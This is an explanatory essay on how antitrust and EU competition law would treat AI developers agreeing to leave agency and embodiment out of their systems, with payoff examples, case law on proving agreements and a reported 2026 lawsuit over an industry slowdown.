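# Antitrust law and industry agreements to leave capabilities out of AI systems

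## What developers would give up, and why competition law applies

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids rival firms from jointly deciding what each should decide alone, such as its prices and products. Its usual targets are cartels, whose members agree to charge more or supply less. The law also applies to an agreement among artificial intelligence (AI) developers to leave a capability out of their systems, because it prevents customers from buying something that competition would probably have provided.

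Developers may have serious reasons for such an agreement. Some people in the industry think certain capabilities are dangerous, and some philosophers object to building machines when nobody can tell whether they have minds. But a developer that gives up a profitable capability alone loses customers to rivals that keep it. Agreeing with those rivals to give it up avoids that loss but exposes all of them to prosecution and lawsuits.

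Developers would give up two capabilities, agency and embodiment. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. An embodied system senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot.

### Agency and embodiment

The most careful definitions of these features come from research on consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 "indicator properties" that one or more scientific theories treat as necessary for consciousness, and describes them in terms that engineers can look for in a machine. Its working hypothesis, which is disputed, is that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Under that hypothesis, a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single indicator is proof. The group found no strong candidate among the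 systems that existed in 2023 and no obvious barrier to building one. A later journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also treats the indicators only as evidence that should raise or lower one's confidence that a particular system is conscious.

Agency, in this list, means "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". Butlin and colleagues started from a textbook definition that counts anything that senses and acts as an agent, including a thermostat, and added three conditions. First, an agent's outputs must affect its later inputs. This excludes AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, because the label it gives to one picture does not affect which picture comes next. Second, an agent must pursue a goal by choosing outputs that bring it closer. Third, it must learn which outputs help, which excludes the thermostat because its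 designer fixed its responses in advance. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success over a run of actions, typically meet all three conditions. The indicator gives extra weight to flexibility between competing goals, because weighing goals against each other may require a common scale of value, and some researchers suggest that pleasure and displeasure provide that scale in conscious beings.

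A system can meet the indicator for embodiment without having a physical body. It must model how its outputs change its inputs, including some systematic effects, and use that model in perception or control. When a person turns their head, the whole scene shifts, but they don't conclude that the room has moved, because the brain tracks the movement and predicts its result. AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world's best Go players, was an agent but wasn't embodied in this sense. It could foresee the consequences of possible moves, but it had no position in space and no limbs to control, and everything it "saw" depended partly on its opponent's replies. By contrast, a program that steers an avatar through a virtual world can count as embodied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also states that the physical body is not the key feature.

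Leaving out both agency and embodiment would weaken the case that a system is conscious, but it would not rule out consciousness. Agency and embodiment are two of the 14 indicators, and a third, a more sophisticated kind of agency guided by general beliefs, depends on the first. A system that lacked all three could still have the other 11.

### Motives for leaving them out

The moral motive is to avoid making things whose moral status nobody can determine. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza set this out as a design principle in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) and more fully in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). Under their "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", developers should not create an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as people. If society gives such machines full consideration,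 rescuers might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. If society withholds full consideration, it may be enslaving or killing beings who deserve as much as their makers do. Developers can avoid both of these grave mistakes by not building the machines.

Schwitzgebel and Garza offer the policy as a guideline that other considerations can outweigh, and they concede that it might prove "quite restrictive". Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) adds that if the science of consciousness stays unsettled, the policy might forbid some of the most advanced AI projects. Part of the case for caution is that creating an AI with human-like standing is optional, and nothing too horrible is likely to happen if people refrain. That is plausible for humanity as a whole, but much less comforting to a company whose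 competitor has not refrained. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests that prohibitions might target the main indicators of consciousness, and Butlin and colleagues' list of indicators includes both agency and embodiment.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, worries instead about people who believe that AI systems are conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but expected believers to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He asked AI companies not to encourage the belief and called for shared design principles across the industry, some of them "perhaps by law". His list of capabilities that would make a system seem conscious includes goal setting and autonomy, but he described the listed capabilities as desirable if developers build them properly. He most wanted to exclude claims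 to have feelings or to want an independent life. A company could follow that advice and still sell agents, so customers would lose far less under such an industry norm than if developers removed agency itself, although the norm too would involve competitors agreeing on the design of their products.

The other motive is danger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned of AI that could design and build its own successor without human help, which would require an agentic system. Rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and that stopping alone would mainly change who was in front. Experience supports the second statement. In 2023 the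 Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers in an open letter to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

Anthropic was discussing a pause, which ends on a date or when a condition is met. A renunciation is a lasting commitment to leave out a kind of feature, and firms that make one give up more. Their customers also lose more, since both kinds of product are already on sale in 2026. Businesses pay for agents that write software and do office work, and manufacturers sell robots that run on AI models. Firms would now have to withdraw products that people use, as well as not launch new ones.

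### The model agreement

Four developers that together have 80% of sales in their market are the parties to the model agreement, a hypothetical case used here to illustrate the legal questions. They agree that for five years none of them will sell AI that pursues goals across sessions without step-by-step instruction, or AI that controls a physical body. The agreement has an end date, like a pause, but five years is long enough in this industry for the effect on buyers to resemble that of a renunciation.

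The agreement's wording would allow some systems that meet the scientific definitions and forbid some that don't. AlphaGo was an agent as Butlin and colleagues use the term, but the agreement would allow such a program because it pursued its goal within a single game. The agreement would also allow an avatar in a virtual world, which may count as embodied, but forbid an AI-controlled factory arm that has no model of how its movements affect what it senses. Wording that matched the scientific indicators exactly would be hard to enforce. Butlin and colleagues point out that an outsider may know a system's architecture, training and behavior and still not know whether it relies on a learned model of its own effects. Finding out would require examining the network's internal workings. A rival or an inspector can, however, observe whether a product moves a robot or continues a task after the user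 has logged off.

It is difficult to estimate how much the four developers would give up. Suleyman observed that an agent becomes less useful the more sub-goals its user has to specify in advance, so a ban on independent pursuit of goals would remove much of what buyers pay for. The loss may also grow during the agreement's term. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, a figure that Felstead cites. At that pace, it would double fifteen times in five years. The trend may well flatten before then, but the developers could not know when they signed what they would be withholding from customers in the last year.

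### One contract, two markets

Suppose for simplicity that only two firms, A and B, sell AI. Each takes in $30 billion a year and spends $20 billion, including $6 billion on research into agents and robots, for a profit of $10 billion. If one firm drops the two features alone, it saves the $6 billion but loses $13 billion in sales, so its profit falls to $3 billion. Some of its customers move to the rival, whose profit rises to $14 billion.

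In the first market, buyers care a lot about the features. If both firms drop them, each loses $8 billion in sales and saves $6 billion on research, so its profit falls to $8 billion.

| Restraint costs money (annual profit in $ billions, A first) | B sells the features | B leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells the features** | 10, 10 | 14, 3 |
| **A leaves them out** | 3, 14 | 8, 8 |

Neither firm will hold back first, because doing so alone cuts its profit from $10 billion a year to $3 billion. Joint restraint would also lower both firms' profits, so they will sign only if they value something besides money. Suppose each firm's owners would give up $3 billion a year to be rid of the danger, which goes away only if both firms stop. Joint restraint is then worth $11 billion a year to each firm, compared with $10 billion if both carry on. But each would still prefer to keep selling while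 the other held back, which is worth $14 billion, so a promise without inspection and penalties would not last. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the idea to competition among AI developers that weakens safety.

In the second market, buyers have no other suppliers to turn to, so if both firms drop the features, buyers keep paying almost as much for a plainer product. Each firm loses only $3 billion in sales and still saves the $6 billion.

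| Restraint raises profit (annual profit in $ billions, A first) | B sells the features | B leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells the features** | 10, 10 | 14, 3 |
| **A leaves them out** | 3, 14 | 13, 13 |

Here each firm gains $3 billion by agreeing, whether or not it believes in the danger. Together the firms were spending more on the features than they earned from them. Each kept spending because a firm that sells the features earns more than one that doesn't, whatever its rival does. Their agreement is a cartel in research and product quality. It needs inspection and penalties for the same reason the safety pact does, which is that a firm earns more by cheating ($14 billion instead of $13 billion).

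The tables differ in only one cell, and the number in it depends on how buyers would respond, which a contract would not show. The two pairs of firms could sign the same text, with the same preamble about safety. Felstead observes that a pause would need commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection to work, and that these also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. Judges and enforcers who read only the document cannot tell which market they are looking at. The firms may not know either, or may have mixed motives, since an executive can sincerely fear agentic AI and also be glad to stop paying for it. Buyers lose the features in both cases, and in the safety case they spend $8 billion less with each firm, which shows how much they wanted those features.

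### Section 1 and Article 101

The main American provision is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* (1890), which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright (the per se rule) and judge the rest by their effects on competition (the rule of reason). The model agreement is horizontal, meaning that it is between competitors at the same level of a market. It also looks like an output restriction, Felstead's term for an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products or services. He gives coordinated limits on AI capabilities as an example of conduct that courts may treat as an output restriction. The Act can also apply to developers based abroad, because it covers import trade and other foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and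 reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce.

Its European counterpart is Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Paragraph 1 prohibits agreements between undertakings (businesses) that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The model agreement closely fits that description, because firms barred from selling a feature for five years have little reason to invest in it. Paragraph 2 makes prohibited agreements void, so if one of the four developers broke its promise and launched an agent, the other three could not enforce the contract against it. Paragraph 3 allows an exemption for agreements that meet four conditions.

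Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can each enforce Section 1 independently. The Justice Department can ask a court to stop the conduct, and only it can bring criminal charges. A violation is a felony, for which a corporation can be fined up to $100 million and an individual can be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. The Federal Trade Commission can order a firm to stop the conduct, and can seek civil penalties if the firm disobeys. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private parties bring most antitrust suits. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies over their leaders' public support for a slowdown.

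Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue because they can recover treble damages, or three times the loss they prove. The Clayton Act gives them this right and, as the FTC's fact sheet *The Antitrust Laws* explains, also lets them seek a court order against future violations. The U.S. Code allows the same threefold recovery for state attorneys general who sue on behalf of residents, and for the federal government when a violation injures its own business or property. A court must subtract from a state's award any amount that duplicates an earlier award for the same injury. Plaintiffs must sue within four years of when their claim arises.

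Suppose that 10 million people subscribe to the four developers' services at $20 a month, and a court finds that they would have paid $19 with competition intact. The overcharge of $1 a month, 5% of the price, would total $120 million a year, or $360 million after trebling. If it lasted for the whole five-year term, the trebled sum would be $1.8 billion.

Few people would sue over $12 a year, or even over $36 after trebling. But in a class action, a few plaintiffs can sue for everyone in their position, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes such actions as common where many people have each lost too little to justify a separate claim. Proving the 5% would be harder. In the first of the two markets above, the firms' revenue falls when they drop the features, so the developers would argue that nobody overpaid. Subscribers would answer that competition would have given them a better product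 for their $20. The prospect of that dispute may be enough to deter a company's general counsel. Felstead expects safety agreements to be discouraged, even if some would survive in court, by the threat of years of litigation, treble damages, and state attorneys general who are not bound by federal enforcement policy.

In Europe, the largest sums come from public fines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Article 101 under *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*. Article 35 of the regulation requires each member state to designate a competition authority to apply the same rules. National courts also apply them and can award injured customers compensation for their actual loss, but not treble damages.

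The European Commission sets a fine by the gravity and duration of the infringement, so each further year of a five-year agreement would increase the fine, up to a ceiling of 10% of the undertaking's total turnover in the business year before the decision. Total turnover includes sales unrelated to AI, so a technology group with €200 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to €20 billion, even if AI subscriptions brought in only €5 billion. A smaller developer might argue that it cannot pay, but the European Commission (2021) asks for clear and objective evidence that the fine would seriously affect the firm's economic viability.

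## When separate acts of restraint become an agreement

The four developers in the model agreement have signed a contract, so nobody would dispute that they agreed. Firms could reach much the same result without a contract. Each could quietly drop agents and robots from its plans, publish a policy against them, or announce that it will hold back if its rivals do. Section 1 applies only to joint conduct, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement as well as harm to competition. Felstead calls agreement the key element of a Section 1 case and points out that there is no agreement when one developer chooses alone to pause.

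Cartel members rarely leave a written contract as evidence, so American courts have had to decide when a plaintiff can prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence. They developed the main tests in cases about film distributors and telephone companies. In September 2026, subscribers asked a California court to find that AI developers had made an agreement.

### Independent choice and parallel conduct

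A firm may decide alone what to sell and to whom. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a manufacturer with no purpose of creating a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to deal. By the same reasoning, a developer can announce that it will sell no agents, and its motive makes no difference under Section 1.

Firms may also watch each other and act alike, as when a gas station matches the price across the street. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors had each refused to supply first-run films to a theater in suburban Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that such parallel behavior does not by itself prove an agreement. The opposite rule would be almost impossible to obey, since every firm has to consider what its rivals are doing when it plans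 its products.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint alleging an agreement to contain facts that, if true, make the agreement plausible and not just conceivable. A suit can therefore fail at the start if it alleges only parallel conduct that could equally be independent. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the regional companies that inherited the old Bell monopoly, alleging that they had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct newcomers in their own. The Supreme Court held that the case should not go forward. Each company had an obvious reason of its own to stay in its territory, because it was used to having that territory to itself. The Court was also concerned that the expense of discovery, when each side must hand over its documents, can push defendants to settle weak claims.

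The subscribers quoted the head of Qwest, one of the companies, who told the press that competing in a neighbor's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar". The Court also considered the rest of his reported remarks, in which he called the business model unsustainable. Judges can therefore read a public statement in full when a plaintiff quotes only part of it.

Suppose a household robot injures a child and four developers withdraw their robots within a month. Fear of being sued gives each of them an obvious reason to do so. A complaint that described only the four withdrawals would probably fail under *Twombly*.

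### Invitations that rivals act on

In 1934 the manager of two affiliated theater chains in Texas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as addressees. He asked them to stop supplying their better films to second-run theaters that charged less than 25 cents for an evening ticket or showed the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. Nobody could show that they had discussed the letter with one another, but in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had agreed.

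Several circumstances persuaded the Court. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter. Each risked losing business if it imposed the terms alone, but all could profit if they all did. The terms departed sharply from past practice, and the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who could have explained the change. The Court added that joining the plan "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited" was enough, even if the distributors had not agreed beforehand.

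A public appeal to AI developers could serve as such an invitation. Each developer that read the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter could see that its rivals had received the same request. If several had paused on the letter's terms, plaintiffs could have compared them with the distributors. The letter's coming from a think tank would not have helped the developers much, because the theater manager wasn't a film distributor either.

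An invitation that nobody accepts is not an agreement, but it can still be unlawful. The FTC can challenge it under a separate statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. In 2006 the agency settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which Valassis would stop competing with its only rival for customers.

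### Plus factors

Courts use the term "plus factors" for the additional facts that turn parallel conduct into evidence of an agreement. Common examples are conduct that would hurt a firm if it acted alone, an abrupt change in practice that market conditions do not explain, and private communication between competitors just before the change. A shared wish to earn more is weak evidence of an agreement, because every firm has it.

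In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the California district courts applied these ideas strictly. Guitar buyers alleged that manufacturers had agreed to set minimum advertised prices under pressure from a large retailer, Guitar Center. The manufacturers had attended the same trade meetings and adopted similar policies over several years. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim because each manufacturer had its own reason to please an important customer, and attending the meetings showed only that they had an opportunity to conspire.

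The most awkward plus factor for AI developers is self-interest. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that drops agents and robots alone loses most of its profit. Even if its rival has already dropped them, doing the same costs the firm $6 billion a year in the market where buyers care a lot about the features, and $1 billion in the other. So if both firms stop at once, an economist would ask what each expected from the other.

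Developers have supplied some of this evidence themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus in the industry that progress may soon have to slow and that no company can risk slowing alone. That is a good argument for government action, but plaintiffs could also use it in court to argue that a simultaneous slowdown by several companies was unlikely to be a coincidence.

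Similar restraint by several firms does not prove that they agreed to it. A firm may hold back because it expects its rivals to resume selling as soon as it does, and firms can hold back this way for years without promising each other anything. Economists call this tacit collusion, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not forbid it. A firm may also fear liability, or its owners may refuse to sell something they consider wrong.

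Plaintiffs who get past *Twombly* later face a harder test under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), which requires evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. In a case about baggage fees, passengers met the first standard but not the second. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told investors that the airline would consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta, its larger rival in Atlanta, did so first. Delta announced a $15 fee about two weeks later, and AirTran matched it within a week. A judge allowed the passengers' complaint to proceed in 2010, but the airlines won without a trial in 2017. An appeals court agreed the next year that the evidence was equally consistent with independent decisions.

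### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *ICI v Commission* (1972), a case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly substitute "practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition" without concluding an agreement. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court added that firms may adapt intelligently to what rivals do or are likely to do, but must not have contact that reveals their future conduct to rivals or influences what rivals do.

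In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court held that a single meeting between competitors could support a finding of concerted practice. Representatives of five Dutch mobile operators had met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers. The Court also confirmed a presumption that a firm which stays in the market takes account of what it has learned from its competitors. The firm has to rebut that presumption, whereas an American plaintiff has to persuade the court that the conversation led to an agreement.

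Silence can also count against a firm. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies that used it a message about a cap on online discounts. The Court held that national judges could presume that an agency that knew of the message had joined the scheme, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts. The facts resemble those of *Interstate Circuit*, but with the presumption, the competition authority has much less to infer.

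Statements made entirely in public are harder to classify. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment (1993), the Court found that producers' quarterly price announcements to customers had not reduced the producers' uncertainty about what rivals would do. It also held that parallel conduct proves concerted action only if there is no other plausible explanation. But the European Commission later objected when 14 container shipping lines regularly announced intended rate increases weeks ahead. It suspected that the announcements were of little use to customers and allowed the lines to test each other's intentions. In 2016 the lines accepted binding commitments to change how they announced prices, but the Commission did not find that they had broken the law.

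An AI developer's public announcement could be useful mainly to customers or mainly to competitors. Customers benefit from knowing that a product they rely on will be withdrawn in March, but they gain much less from a statement that the whole industry should release fewer agents. That statement mainly interests the companies that would have to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms can reach a common understanding by answering each other's public announcements. The California plaintiffs allege that roughly this happened in September 2026.

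### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026. The users live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their single claim under Section 1 is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which the plaintiffs call a restraint on output and quality.

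According to the complaint, as summarized in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Accused of Agreeing to Slow AI Progress* (Levine, 2026), executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since that month. The statement appears to be the July 28 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, asks the US government to help build tools for a verifiable brake on AI development. More than 1,290 employees of AI companies signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

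On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that we "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The plaintiffs treat this essay as an offer to competitors. The table lists the statements that followed, as reported by Levine and Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

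| Date in September 2026 | Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Amodei calls for "industry-wide coordination" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Offer |
| 12, within about an hour | Musk reposts the proposal and writes "Dario is right" | Acceptance |
| 12 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, writes "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and commits OpenAI to the plan's first step | Acceptance |
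| 12 | Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the essay the right path forward and links it to his own proposal for an industry standards body | Acceptance |
| 14 | Altman says that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption | Evidence of intent |
| 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

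These plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas most conspiracy complaints describe secret meetings. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns.

The plaintiffs also use Amodei's caution against him. In the essay, he wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs reply that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the conduct. They argue that the request shows the companies recognized their plan as coordination, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows they went ahead anyway.

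Amodei's request for a waiver is weaker evidence of an agreement than it looks. People often ask for permission because they have not yet acted, and a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover a deal to slow down. If courts treated such requests as confessions, companies would stop making them. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it suggests that some joint work had started before Amodei asked, but it doesn't establish that the work concerned the pace of development.

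The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to a private bargain among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The defendants' responses to the complaint were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled a first case conference for December 23, 2026.

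### Weak points in the complaint

None of the four companies immediately answered Huamani's request for comment. Their executives' earlier statements, however, point to several defenses.

The defendants can first argue that their statements don't make clear what they agreed to do. The Texas theater manager named a price of 25 cents, and anyone could check whether a distributor had imposed it. None of the statements in the table sets a rate of progress, an end date or a condition for resuming full speed. Musk's three words could mean that he agreed with Amodei's diagnosis, that he agreed with the remedy, or that he would change SpaceXAI's plans. The plaintiffs can answer that Section 1 covers informal understandings and that the working group could have settled the details. But *Twombly* requires facts suggesting that the group did settle them, and a series of meetings shows only that it had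 the opportunity.

The clearest commitment was to outside evaluation. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, with offices, badges and laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this step, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Two companies can admit safety inspectors without agreeing to release weaker models. Altman's comment about an exemption came after he had welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, and Huamani quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". A judge who reads the whole remark, as the Supreme Court did with the Qwest interview, may conclude that he was talking about safety work.

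The evidence also differs between defendants. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners, and the executives who signed the July statement came from those three companies. The published summaries of the complaint offer little evidence against SpaceXAI beyond Musk's post. A judge could dismiss the claim against SpaceXAI and let the rest continue.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* concede that the slowdown had not yet affected products on sale, because development takes months, but they say that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. They can show plenty of communication between the companies but no parallel conduct so far. This is nearly the reverse of *Twombly*, where the telephone subscribers could show parallel conduct but hardly any communication. Section 1 does not strictly require parallel conduct, since the Supreme Court held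 in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that the offense is complete once the parties have agreed. Without parallel conduct, however, the plaintiffs cannot rely on the main inference in *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors complied with the requests in the letter.

Injury is the hardest part. The plaintiffs say they pay the same price for a service that improves more slowly than it would have under competition, and they call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge. The theory is reasonable in principle, but it requires an estimate of how fast models would have improved without the agreement, and the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared.

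METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. If an agreement stretched that to five months from the day it was made, the longest tasks AI could complete would be about a third shorter after a year than they would have been under competition, but only about 0.7% shorter after six days. Even the six-day figure assumes an immediate effect, which the plaintiffs do not claim.

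The claim for an injunction avoids much of this problem. Plaintiffs must have suffered an injury to win damages under Section 4 of the Clayton Act, but under Section 16 they can seek an order against threatened loss. If the judge finds an agreement plausible, the claim for an injunction is therefore stronger than the claim for damages. The baggage-fee case suggests that the plaintiffs might reach discovery and still lose, unless the companies' internal messages show a commitment that their public statements do not.

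Amodei returned to the subject in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken toward them. The plaintiffs say they have no objection to these two courses, lobbying for a law and acting alone.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave too little time for safety. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and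 left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

As a published policy, the promise in OpenAI's Charter is unilateral. OpenAI did not ask any rival to hold back, and no rival gave anything in return. The promise applies if a competitor gets far ahead, so it differs from an offer to slow down if others do too. A customer who sued over the Charter alone would struggle to name the other party to the agreement.

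That would change once OpenAI acted on it. A firm can stop competing by itself, but it can lend engineers, computing power or research only to a rival that agrees to take them. The "case-by-case agreements" would therefore be contracts between competitors, and one of the terms could be that OpenAI leaves the market. If there were four developers, customers would be left with three. In court, OpenAI could point to the Charter as a plan it had announced years earlier for reasons of safety, and a plaintiff could cite the same text to show that the purpose of the contract was to end competition.

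Even checking whether the trigger has been met could raise antitrust concerns. To judge whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI would want to know about the rival's unreleased models and research plans. If the rival shared that information, it would be the kind of exchange that the EU's rules on concerted practices are meant to prevent, possibly before either company had decided anything.

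### From silence to a signed contract

Developers could pursue the aims of the model agreement in five ways, listed from least to greatest risk that a court would find an agreement.

1. *Silent omission.* Each developer leaves out agents and robots without comment. This is conscious parallelism at most, and *Twombly* protects it unless plaintiffs can add plus factors. The high cost of stopping alone would be one, and private talks shortly beforehand would be a much stronger one. In Europe, *Wood Pulp* protects the developers if there is another plausible explanation.

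2. *A published policy.* One developer announces that it will sell neither product for five years, whatever its rivals do. It has made no agreement. If three rivals then publish policies with the same five-year term and the same definition of an agent, the matching details are hard to explain as four separate decisions. Felstead sees little antitrust concern where each company decides for itself under public pressure, as in the loosest of the pausing schemes that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed.

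3. *A policy conditional on rivals.* A developer says that it will leave the features out if the others verifiably do the same. Anthropic's statement about pausing has this form, although it stopped short of a firm promise. The announcement is an invitation, and rivals who act on it are in much the same position as the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. If nobody responds, there is still some risk of an FTC case. European authorities could find a concerted practice more easily, particularly if the companies talk privately about verification.

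4. *A joint statement.* All four developers sign a text saying that they intend not to sell the features. Plaintiffs no longer have to infer contact between them, and the argument moves to whether the words commit anyone to anything. "We share these concerns" probably does not, whereas "none of us will release such a system before 2031" almost certainly does.

5. *A signed contract.* This is the model agreement itself. The developers cannot deny that they agreed, under American or European law, and would have to defend what they agreed to.

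## How a United States court would judge an agreement to leave out a feature

Courts apply Section 1 only to agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Its text forbids every agreement that restrains trade, but nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade. If developers signed something like the model agreement, the outcome of a case against them would depend on how the judge decides what is unreasonable and how much of the developers' explanation the judge is willing to consider.

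### Three levels of review

Under the per se rule, the judge does not consider the defendants' explanation for their agreement. Courts reserve the rule for kinds of agreement that almost always harm competition, such as price fixing. Defendants who made such an agreement lose even if it did no harm. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court compared per se rules to speed limits. Some drivers can speed safely, but the police don't have to prove danger in each case. The Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only for per se offenses, so the choice of rule can also determine whether executives risk prison.

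Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect, such as higher prices or lower output.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive rationale, meaning a benefit to competition.
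3. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

Most rule-of-reason cases end at the first step, where the plaintiff must prove substantial harm to competition. A group of professors told the Supreme Court that plaintiffs had lost 809 of 897 such cases since 1977, or 90%, because they could not prove it. Defendants therefore try hard to have their agreements judged under the rule of reason.

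The quick look is a shortcut for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone who knows a little economics. The plaintiff can skip a detailed market study, and the defendants must immediately justify the agreement. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court found that a professional association's limits on dentists' advertising did not qualify for a quick look, because they might have protected patients from misleading claims. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* points out that the justices saw a broad range of possible levels of scrutiny, so a judge who rejects the quick look need not demand a full market study.

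### Why limits on output are normally illegal per se

When competing sellers agree to supply less, buyers bid for what is left and prices rise. An output restriction can therefore do the same harm as price fixing, and courts ordinarily treat the two alike. The leading case is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, limited how many football games its members could sell to television, and no team could appear more than six times in two years. When a group of colleges negotiated a more generous contract with the network NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part.

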